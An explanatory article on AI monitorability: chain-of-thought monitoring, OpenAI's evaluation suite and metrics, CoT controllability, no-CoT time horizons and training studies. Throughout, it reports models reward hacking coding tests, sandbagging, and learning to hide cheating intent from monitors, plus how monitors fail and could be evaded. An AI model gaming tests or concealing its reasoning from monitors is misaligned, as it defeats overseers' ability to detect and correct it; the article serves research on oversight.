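# Monitorability of AI systems: how design and training choices affect what overseers can observe

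## What monitorability means and what overseers can observe

Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify relevant properties of an AI system's behaviour from the available evidence. The overseer, or monitor, can be a person, but developers now typically use a second AI model because an AI agent can take thousands of steps in an afternoon. A monitor can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, and its records help investigators work out what went wrong.

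Since late 2024, the leading language models have written text for themselves, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Monitors can read this text, an unusual advantage that may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties behind monitorability during pre-release testing of frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Design choices can add to the loss. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reported architecture lets more of the reasoning happen without text, and a public dispute followed over whether lower cost and better performance justify losing reasoning that people can read.

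### Definitions

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) defines monitorability, as the company's earlier work did, as how well people can identify a given aspect of what a model does, for instance whether an action will cause harm. Monitorability therefore depends on which aspect overseers are trying to identify. They might easily tell whether a model is about to delete files but struggle to tell whether it is holding back effort on a test.

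UK AISI's primer *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability more broadly than OpenAI does, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended, judging by its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. To apply it, an overseer needs some idea of what the system's users or developers intended. OpenAI's definition requires only a specific question with a checkable answer, which makes it easier to turn into a test score.

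UK AISI also uses a shorter working definition in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), where monitorability is the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. This definition makes it clearer than the longer ones do that monitorability depends on the monitor. If a developer replaces a weak monitor with a strong one, the same agent becomes more monitorable even though it hasn't changed.

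### Actions, chain of thought and activations

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program that calculates delivery charges. One automated test fails because the program returns £6.90 for a 3-kilogram parcel instead of £7.40. The agent could fix the formula, or it could add a line that returns £7.40 whenever the parcel weighs 3 kilograms. The added line would make the test pass but leave most other customers with the wrong price.

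Action-only monitoring uses only the files the agent opens, the commands it runs, the edits it makes and the message it sends at the end. Here the offending line is in the edit. A careful reviewer would notice it in a patch of ten lines but might mistake it for a real pricing rule in a patch of two thousand. The edit also doesn't show whether the agent cheated or misunderstood the task, which matters to a developer deciding whether to fix a prompt or retrain a model. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which summarises an AISI report that drew on interviews with 25 experts, describes action-only monitoring as a floor that works where a harmful action is obviously incriminating but is not enough alone. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the experts disagreed about how far developers could rely on it if they added safeguards that block, undo or re-run suspicious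 steps.

The chain of thought can show why the agent is making the edit, often before the edit happens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that models that exploit flaws in their tasks often state this outright, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Taylor ranks the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. But it doesn't show anything the model works out without writing it down. Special-casing a single test takes little thought, so the agent could go straight to the edit, or write a few bland words about handling an edge case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that reading the chain of thought will not catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

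Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. Someone with access to the model can record them and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects patterns that accompanied cheating in labelled examples. A probe might flag the delivery-charge edit even if the agent wrote nothing about it. But it detects only the kind of behaviour it was trained to detect, and it may respond to something that often occurs alongside cheating, such as the presence of test files, rather than to cheating itself. Taylor reports that simple probes are entering production use, while more advanced methods are still experimental and too immature for broad safety-critical work.

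AISI also counts messages between agents among the things overseers can observe. If the agents write to one another in ordinary language, these messages raise much the same problems for a monitor as other outputs.

### Why long reasoning has passed through text

Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

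The model has a fixed number of layers, so it uses as many to predict the word after "once upon a" as to predict the token that completes a difficult proof. It can do many computations in parallel within one layer, but a step that needs the result of an earlier step must happen in a higher layer. A longer prompt doesn't allow more sequential steps, because information inside the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones.

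The only way for a model to send a result back to its first layer is to write it as a token, which becomes input on the next run. All the layers can then build on that token, much as a person doing long division on paper builds on the digits already written instead of holding them in their head. In a model with *L* layers, the longest chain of dependent steps without any intermediate text is about *L*. If the model first writes *n* tokens of reasoning, the limit rises to about *n* × *L*. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 100,000 layer-steps instead of 100.

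Korbak and colleagues argue that once a task requires enough sequential steps, a model has to put some of its working in the chain of thought, where overseers can read it, because it has nowhere else to keep it. They cite a 2024 theoretical result by Zhiyuan Li and co-authors that a chain of thought makes a transformer strictly more powerful. How many steps a model can take without writing any down depends on its design. A looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before each token, can take more steps without producing more text. A conventional model that learns to do more work in a single pass also has less need to write.

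This argument shows that information must pass through the text, but not that people can understand it. The tokens could in principle carry a private code, although as a result of training they usually do not.

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal weights to improve the predictions. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of *N* tokens,

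perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | all tokens before *i*) )

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options each time. Lower means better prediction. Korbak and colleagues credit pretraining with a strong tendency to use words in the chain of thought roughly as people use them.

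In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For reasoning models, the score often depends only on the outcome, such as whether the code passes its tests or the answer is right. If the grader ignores the chain of thought, training shapes that text only insofar as it helps produce a better result. The chain of thought is therefore worth reading, because it can contain an intention to cheat that graders would punish in a final answer. But this kind of scoring also doesn't reward the model for keeping its chain of thought legible.

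### Visibility, faithfulness and interpretability

The assumption that people can oversee a model if its reasoning is visible combines distinct claims, which Li, Ma and colleagues separate in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (November 2026).

Visibility means only that an observer has access to some reasoning trace. That access may be partial, as when a provider releases a summary instead of the raw text. A summary can drop the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor would have used, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects the computation that produced the behaviour. Monitorability, as Li and colleagues use the term, is relative to a given class of monitors. It requires a monitor in that class to detect the target property more accurately than a simple baseline on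 cases it has not seen before. Interpretability is the wider effort to explain a network's behaviour from its internals. Li and colleagues single out one demanding form, localizability, in which researchers can find a compact part of the network and change the behaviour predictably by intervening there.

A reasoning trace can have either faithfulness or monitorability without the other. Suppose the delivery-charge agent has in effect chosen its trick before it writes anything, and then writes "I'll hard-code this value". The sentence is a poor record of how the agent made the decision, but it is enough for a monitor to catch the trick. Conversely, a trace might accurately record each step of an argument but be too technical for the monitor to judge.

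Li and colleagues ran two studies to show the gap. In one, DeepSeek-14B, a small open model, analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether its analyses were right. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the model's answer and even the reference answer. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 42% of 59 held-out tasks, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. The jury unanimously accepted a false claim that embedded null characters would cause a buffer overflow. The functions involved all stop at the same null character, so no overflow occurs. Yet there was some sign that the reasoning was connected to the model's internal computation. Removing the direction in the activations that the researchers associated with identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed 5 to 11, a modest difference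 (p = 0.051).

The other study used multiple-choice questions, some with a false hint that an expert favoured a wrong option. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly identified whether the hint had swayed the answer in all 22 test cases. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the trace added no measurable benefit. Seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the network failed. Most traces (73%) mentioned the expert, but that does not establish that they described how the hint affected the model.

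These are small experiments on older models, and checking a security analysis is harder than noticing a stated plan to cheat, so the results are weak evidence of how well monitors catch misbehaviour in general. Li and colleagues expect newer models to make better monitors. The results do support the narrower claim that a monitor can fail on a faithful trace and succeed on an unfaithful one.

Other researchers now also distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) examines whether a trace holds enough evidence to detect a specified behaviour, and does not assess whether the trace is faithful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures each with its own test. For faithfulness, a predictor reads the model's reasoning on one question and guesses the model's answer to a similar one. For monitorability,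 the experimenters introduce an influence that changes the model's answer, and a monitor given only the chain of thought has to detect that influence.

Faithfulness and monitorability are still related. A trace that omits the real reason for an action can give a monitor no sign of a problem, and some researchers have proposed using faithfulness tests as a stand-in for monitorability. Korbak and colleagues noted that these tests typically covered only simple question answering. They called for evaluations that also measure monitorability directly, for example by checking how well monitors catch misbehaving agents in test environments. Direct measurements are more relevant to deciding whether to let an agent run.

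### The 2025 position paper

The paper Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025 is the natural starting point for the disputes that followed. It argues from the transformer's design and earlier findings that the chain of thought gives overseers a monitoring opportunity they could easily lose, and it reports no new experiments. Its 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI, writing as individuals, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

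Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why reasoning appears in text. Models cannot complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and they tend to write it out even on tasks they could manage without it. An agent that special-cases one test has no need to write about it, so a monitor depends on the agent's habit of doing so. An agent that plans over many steps to copy its own weights to an outside server, while avoiding detection, probably does need to write. Habit is the weaker protection because it could disappear if a model became aware that someone was reading, or if training penalised long reasoning and the model learned to skip steps. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the recorded success of monitoring came from need and how much from habit.

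Even when a model needs to write out reasoning to complete a task, overseers may not see all of it. The model might write out the innocent part and do the incriminating part in its activations. The safety case also assumes that the most serious harms require long reasoning, which the paper leaves open. The paper describes this as likely for sabotage and escape, but less likely for other dangerous actions, especially as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

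They named four developments that could end the opportunity:

- More reinforcement learning on outcomes. With less of the training signal coming from human text and human judgement, the chain of thought might drift away from readable English, as earlier experiments with smaller models had suggested.
- Direct training on the chain of thought. Rewarding reasoning for being short, tidy or inoffensive might make it a less accurate guide to how the model reaches its decisions.
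- Indirect pressure. Training the final answer to look good can affect the reasoning too, since the same weights often produce both. Developers who use the chain of thought to find and fix cheating in their training tasks may also, over several rounds, favour models whose cheating does not show.
- New architectures that reason in activations, known as latent reasoning, which might not need to put any of their thinking into words.

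The paper recommended that frontier developers build standard evaluations of monitorability and publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. It also recommended that they weigh the scores when deciding what to train and deploy. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability fell during training, or explain in the system card why it went ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read.

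Korbak and colleagues did not call for a ban, and allowed that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment. They warned that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They took no position on whether companies should show the chain of thought to users, which would let outsiders report problems but would also give companies a reason to train their models to write respectable-looking text. They recommended monitoring the chain of thought only as an addition to other safety research.

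In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum turned much of this into proposed industry norms. It asked developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and to prefer architectures that need written text for long serial reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. On trade-offs, it went slightly further than the 2025 paper, suggesting that a developer might forgo a small gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much less legible. Both preferences apply only "all else equal", and the brief allows other considerations to override them. It doesn't specify how much legibility would have to be lost before a developer should not go ahead.

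## OpenAI's monitorability tests and how they score a model

In December 2025, OpenAI published a suite of 13 monitorability evaluations covering 24 test environments. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability five months earlier. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the suite and its first results. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Melody Guan and colleagues, later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

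The 2025 scores are out of date because they cover OpenAI's models only up to GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are still in use. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and said OpenAI would report results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models.

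### Three kinds of test

In each test, a monitor predicts something about an agent's behaviour, and the experimenters compare the prediction with an answer they established separately. OpenAI sorts the tests into intervention, process and outcome-property evaluations, according to how the experimenters get that answer. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of the tests on 12 mostly newer models. The tasks in those six tests show how each kind of evaluation works.

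Intervention tests measure whether changing the agent's input changes its behaviour. In one, the agent answers a graduate-level science question many times as written and many times with a hint that points to a particular option. If it picks that option more often with the hint, the hint must have swayed some of its answers. The monitor reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint had an influence. This tests whether the monitor can tell why the agent behaved as it did, which is harder than telling what it did.

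Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. For a set of physics questions, annotators listed the theorems that each solution requires. An agent that reasons its way to the right answer should have used one of those sets of theorems, so the monitor should be able to find a complete set in the chain of thought.

Outcome-property tests concern a property of the agent's output that the experimenters can check. In Flaky Tools, the agent has to answer a question about a chart that the experimenters have removed. An honest agent would point out that the image is missing. A separate grader reads the final answer and records whether the agent misleadingly answered anyway. The monitor has to predict the grader's verdict from the agent's reasoning, without seeing the answer.

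| Test | Kind | What the monitor looks for | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA with hints | Intervention | Influence of a hinted answer | 0.18–0.91 |
| WMDP | Intervention | Deliberate wrong answers prompted by an incentive | 0.03–0.92 |
| Memory Advice | Intervention | Influence of stored information about the user | 0.87–0.98 |
| Scruples | Intervention | Influence of a suggested, incorrect moral judgement | 0.00–0.22 |
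| GPQA Physics | Process | Theorems the agent used | 0.87–0.96 |
| Flaky Tools | Outcome-property | A misleading answer about a missing chart | 0.44–0.82 |

Van Deventer and colleagues measured these scores in 2026. The three kinds of test use somewhat different formulas, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Some scores are also very noisy. For example, Qwen3-32B's WMDP score was 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.42. Still, a model can be easy to monitor for one property and almost impossible to monitor for another. In 2025, OpenAI also found very low monitorability on Scruples, in a suite where its models otherwise did well.

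### The g-mean² score

The basic metric multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it doesn't flag cases that lack it. The name g-mean² comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 chains of thought from Flaky Tools, and 200 of them led to misleading answers. It flags 160 of the 200, for a TPR of 0.80, and correctly passes 720 of the other 800, for a TNR of 0.90. Its score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time on these cases, but it would score zero because its TPR would be zero. Flagging everything also scores zero. Flagging half the cases at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, and no other rate of random flagging does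 better. This makes 0.25 a better reference point for a poor monitor than zero.

The score does not depend on how common the misbehaviour is. If the same monitor checked 10,000 runs, 10 of them misleading, it would catch about 8 and raise about 999 false alarms. A developer would need a much higher TNR before acting on every flag.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because an agent sometimes picks the hinted answer for its own reasons. Let *p₁* be the share of runs that end in the hinted answer when the hint is present, and *p₀* the share when it is absent. Then

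*q* = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

is the smallest fraction of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused. The metric divides the monitor's raw detection rate by *q*, caps the result at 1, and multiplies it by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one from runs with the hint and one from runs without it.

For example, the agent might choose the hinted answer in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it. Then *q* = (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 0.60, so the hint accounts for at least 30 of the 50 answers. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, its raw rate is 0.48 and its adjusted rate is 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80. With true negative rates of 0.90 and 0.98, the score is 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.98), or about 0.75.

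The adjustment favours the monitor, because the hint may have caused more than 30 of the answers, and some of the 24 flags may be on answers the hint did not cause. *Learning to Be Monitored* identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that the monitor is meant to judge whether a given answer would have been different without the hint, and the recorded outcomes do not show that for any single run.

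### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI tested its own recent reasoning models, including o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. It also tested three models from other developers that expose their full chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model. It judged most of the models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs in almost every setting. When OpenAI let the monitor of o4-mini reason for longer, its predictions also improved faster if it could see the chain of thought. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, used the same metric and also found much lower scores for every model when the monitor saw only the response written for the user.

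Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also improved monitorability by asking models follow-up questions after they had finished, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while the original reasoning was still in context. This was especially effective for models that had reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor could see only the model's answer to the follow-up and not its new chain of thought, which suggests that much of the extra evidence was in reasoning that the model left out of its answer.

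A short chain of thought isn't necessarily harder to monitor, however. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* reports that three small open models trained to reason more briefly still mostly acknowledged what had influenced their answers. Acknowledging the influence of a user's suggestion may take only a sentence. Monitorability could still fall under very heavy compression, and the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning was than the original model's, not on its absolute length.

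OpenAI had less evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning, which it measured in only two of its frontier training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might still reduce monitorability.

Late in one of those runs, the score fell on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The experimenters tested each question 30 times with an incentive to sandbag and 30 times without it, and kept every question on which the incentive appeared to have some effect. With so few trials, about half of the questions with no real effect will appear to have a positive one by chance, so the monitor ends up looking for sandbagging that did not happen.

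The new procedure uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a question's effect is large enough to count, and the other 12 to calculate the score. If the same runs were used for both, the questions that passed would tend to be those whose effects looked large by chance, which would exaggerate the score. OpenAI now reports no score when fewer than 10% of the questions pass. Too few passed from about step 600 of training onward, so the scores after that point don't show whether monitorability was lost or preserved.

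All these scores also depend on the monitor. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models as monitors on the same reasoning traces, and the models' average scores ranged from 39 to 68 on a scale from 0 to 100. The wording of the question mattered too. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 41 at detecting reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, when the question described the specific trick, but only 3 when it asked about the behaviour in general terms. Developers comparing two models, or two versions of one model, therefore need to use the same monitor and instructions for both. These results are hard to reconcile with *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which applied the metric to models during reinforcement learning and treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model under test.

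### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability. It pretrained a series of models with amounts of compute spanning a hundredfold range, used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared the models' monitorability when their average pass rates on three benchmarks were equal.

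OpenAI found that a small model that reasons at length is generally easier to monitor than a large model that matches its capability with a short chain of thought, but the small model uses more computing power in total. Suppose both models solve 60% of a set of problems, and the large model might solve 65% if it used that extra computing power to reason for longer. (These percentages are invented.) A developer who chooses the small model uses more computation than the large model needed to reach 60%, and gives up the five percentage points that the same computation could have added. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the added computation and the lost capability. It described the loss of capability as slight and the gain in monitorability as large, and said that developers might have to accept the tax to deploy more capable models safely.

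The size of the tax in this experiment is only a rough guide. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability benchmarks covered much the same subjects as the training, so the smaller models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, which matters when a coding agent has to write several times as much before it acts.

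### CoT controllability

These tests need examples of the behaviour a monitor is supposed to detect, and OpenAI notes that such examples may become scarce as models misbehave less often in tests. Tests of harmless properties, such as which theorem a model used, would still work, but nobody knows how well they predict failures in real use. Two later measures, which OpenAI calls "imperfect proxies for monitorability", avoid this shortage of examples by measuring what a model could do to escape a monitor, whether or not it tries. One is CoT controllability, a model's ability to change the content or style of its chain of thought when instructed to. The other is how much the model can work out without a chain of thought.

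In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test of controllability called CoT-Control. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a word relevant to the problem. A model's score is the share of its reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

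The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often contained statements that they were breaking the instruction, but they kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. Controllability was somewhat higher in larger open models and lower when models reasoned for longer. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths, although OpenAI reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning can also increase it. The March study concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. OpenAI proposed using the test as an early warning and began reporting the scores in its system cards with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

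There were already reasons to doubt that the low scores would last. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the independent evaluator METR, noted that the score had risen from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. He also fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control, which uses largely different instructions, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. So little training probably brought out an ability the models already had, and ordinary changes in training might do the same by accident. However, 8.8% is still low, and developers are unlikely to train for controllability on purpose. He did not test whether the fine-tuned models were harder to monitor.

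In October 2026, Van Deventer and colleagues argued that the controllability score mixes different abilities, some of which may have little to do with evading a monitor. For example, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B start their reasoning with the word "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when the instructions rule it out, so they usually fail at the first word when told to reason in capitals. When the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for Qwen and from 3% to 23% for OLMo. Adding a worked example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised compliance further, to 49% for Qwen and 37% for OLMo.

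So models seemed unable to control their reasoning partly because they habitually start it the same way. Beginning with "Okay" would not stop a model from leaving out an incriminating step or adding a misleading one. Existing tests may therefore understate how much control a model has later in its reasoning.

The researchers then compared 12 models on eight instructions. Six asked the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to change the style, for example by writing in Spanish. Models that did well on one of these six tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both instructions, and −1 means the reverse order.) The other two instructions asked the model to leave out either a particular word or the first person, and their correlation was 0.74. The average correlation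 between the two groups was −0.29, so models that were better at one group tended to be somewhat worse at the other. A single controllability score averages both groups, so a model could improve at leaving things out while its overall score fell.

Leaving things out seems closer to what a model would need to do to hide a plan, and some evidence suggests that it matters more. On the physics process test, models that were better at the two word-suppression tasks were harder to monitor (correlations of −0.55 and −0.37), while models that were better at the other six tasks were easier to monitor. On Scruples, however, all eight abilities correlated with higher monitorability, though nearly every model scored close to zero on that test. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were just 12 models and almost all of them did very well or very badly on several tests. Still, they are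 enough to justify reporting each type of control separately, as the researchers recommend.

Even a better test of this kind would measure only whether a model follows a user's instructions about its chain of thought. A model might fail to write in capitals on request but still be able to hide its reasoning for its own purposes. Another might have full control over its reasoning and no inclination to hide anything. A model without such control can still become hard to monitor, for instance because its training penalised incriminating thoughts.

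### The no-CoT time horizon

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to control its chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises "Think Fast", a 2026 project by 21 researchers that measured how hard such problems can be. The team gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

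The team measured difficulty by how long a person takes to solve each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. For some benchmarks they had recorded times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest they relied on estimates by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had examples of human times to work from. For each model they then fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (log *h* − log *t*)))

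Here *t* is the time a human takes to solve a question, and *k* sets how steeply success declines as questions get harder. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the model's no-CoT time horizon. For GPT-5.5, it was about three minutes.

As a check on the human times, the team also gave o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, eight attempts at each question and measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens in its shortest correct attempt. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

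The time horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days, and the token measure had doubled every 437 days. Both doubled more slowly than the time horizon for software tasks on which models could reason in writing, which earlier research found doubled every 182 days, since most of the progress after GPT-4 came from written reasoning. Ward and colleagues forecast that, if the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, or almost 10 minutes by 2030 at the slow end of the confidence interval. A change in how developers build models could break the trend. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

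The authors think three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for long-term plotting, such as deciding to collude with other copies of itself, and expect that 25 minutes would allow much more subversion.

As a guide to monitorability, the time horizon may be too low or too high. It may be too low because reasoning models don't usually answer at once, and might do better with other prompts. A model could also hide some of its working in innocent-looking text, which the test does not count. The horizon may be too high because some of the benchmarks reward recall of facts, so part of the apparent reasoning may be memory. It also measures only what a model could do unseen, and a monitor can still catch a model that writes out its reasoning when it doesn't need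 to.

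## Penalising bad thoughts: OpenAI's coding-agent experiment and later training studies

A model can become hard to monitor even if it still writes out its reasoning, because training can teach it to leave out the parts that reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI demonstrated this in a March 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it edited a codebase until a set of automated tests passed. The reward depended on the tests, and flaws in the environments let the agent pass them without doing the work. It could end the program with a success code before all the tests had run, or trigger an error that made the testing software skip them. The agent learned to use both tricks across many tasks.

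The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent. It caught about 95% of this cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and about 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. The agent often wrote down its plan to cheat, so the monitor didn't need to understand the code as well as the agent did.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so the agent lost points when its chain of thought showed an intention to cheat. With a little of this training, the agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly. With much more, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer showed the intention.

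To see how a reward can do this, suppose, with invented numbers, that passing the tests earns 1 point, a flag from the monitor subtracts 1 point, and the agent can honestly solve a task one time in five. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 points on average. Cheating earns nothing if the agent announces its plan, but 1 point if it doesn't, because the text contains nothing for the monitor to flag.

At first, the model states its plan in nearly every cheating attempt, so honest attempts score higher and cheating declines. But the model's wording varies between attempts, and occasionally it cheats without mentioning the trick in its reasoning. That attempt earns the full point, and training reinforces both the bland reasoning and the cheating edit. Over many rounds, such attempts can replace the others. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because the reward doesn't depend on whether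 the reasoning matches the edit.

By this calculation, the danger is greatest on tasks the agent can't yet do, because an agent that could solve every task honestly would gain nothing by cheating. The developer also gets little warning, because the monitor raises fewer flags whether the agent has stopped cheating or has only stopped mentioning it. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers might have to avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought and accept a "monitorability tax", which here means giving up a penalty that could have suppressed some of the cheating.

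### When rewards damage the chain of thought

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites one in which penalising particular strings of text led models to encode their reasoning, but in others the chain of thought stayed legible under similar pressure. A 2026 framework explains the difference by separating two parts of the reward. The output reward depends only on the final result, so it shapes the computation that the model has to perform. The chain-of-thought reward depends only on the reasoning text, so it shapes the words. The effect on monitorability depends on how the two fit together:

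- In conflict: no text that earns a high chain-of-thought reward can describe the computation that earns a high output reward. OpenAI's penalty was of this kind, since the tests rewarded cheating and the monitor punished any mention of it.
- Orthogonal: some text can satisfy both. A model rewarded for writing in capitals can still announce in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- Aligned: text that earns a high chain-of-thought reward also helps the model get a better result, as when a grader rewards logically sound steps in a proof.

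The tests of this framework used two tasks, planting a backdoor in code and tracking the state of a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability fell sharply under rewards that were in conflict by the framework's definition and stayed high under the rest. The conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, which may be why there was no obfuscation in some earlier experiments.

The framework assumes that the model's reasoning starts out transparent and that the important computation happens in the text. It also requires a developer to know what the output reward encourages. If nobody has noticed that the tests reward cheating, penalising talk of cheating will look harmless.

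A routine part of training can also put pressure on the reasoning text. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of UK AISI, told models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these, but the models learned to do so anyway. One training run included a KL penalty, a common addition that reduces the reward as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model. The reasoning did not match the cheating in that run, but it did in the run without the penalty. One plausible explanation, which two runs are not enough to confirm, is that the original model would seldom write about breaking the instruction, so the penalty discouraged such text, while the reward for passing tests was large enough to outweigh the penalty on the code.

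Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found low monitorability even when the reasoning itself was not rewarded. They trained three open models on three tasks, each with a correct reward and a flawed one. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit and the flawed reward favoured exceeding it. In the second, the model had to score two responses that people had judged equally good, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model had to write code, and the flawed reward favoured code that passed some tests and failed others. Models trained on the flawed rewards exploited them in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for those trained on the correct rewards.

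A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the exploits. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length. The average g-mean² score was 0.13, below the 0.25 that random flagging can achieve. The scores were low throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show a fall from a previously high level, despite the paper's title. Exceeding a word limit or favouring one company also takes little reasoning, whereas OpenAI's agent had to find a way round a set of tests. Korbak and colleagues' distinction between need and habit therefore suggests that a model could learn these tricks without writing about them.

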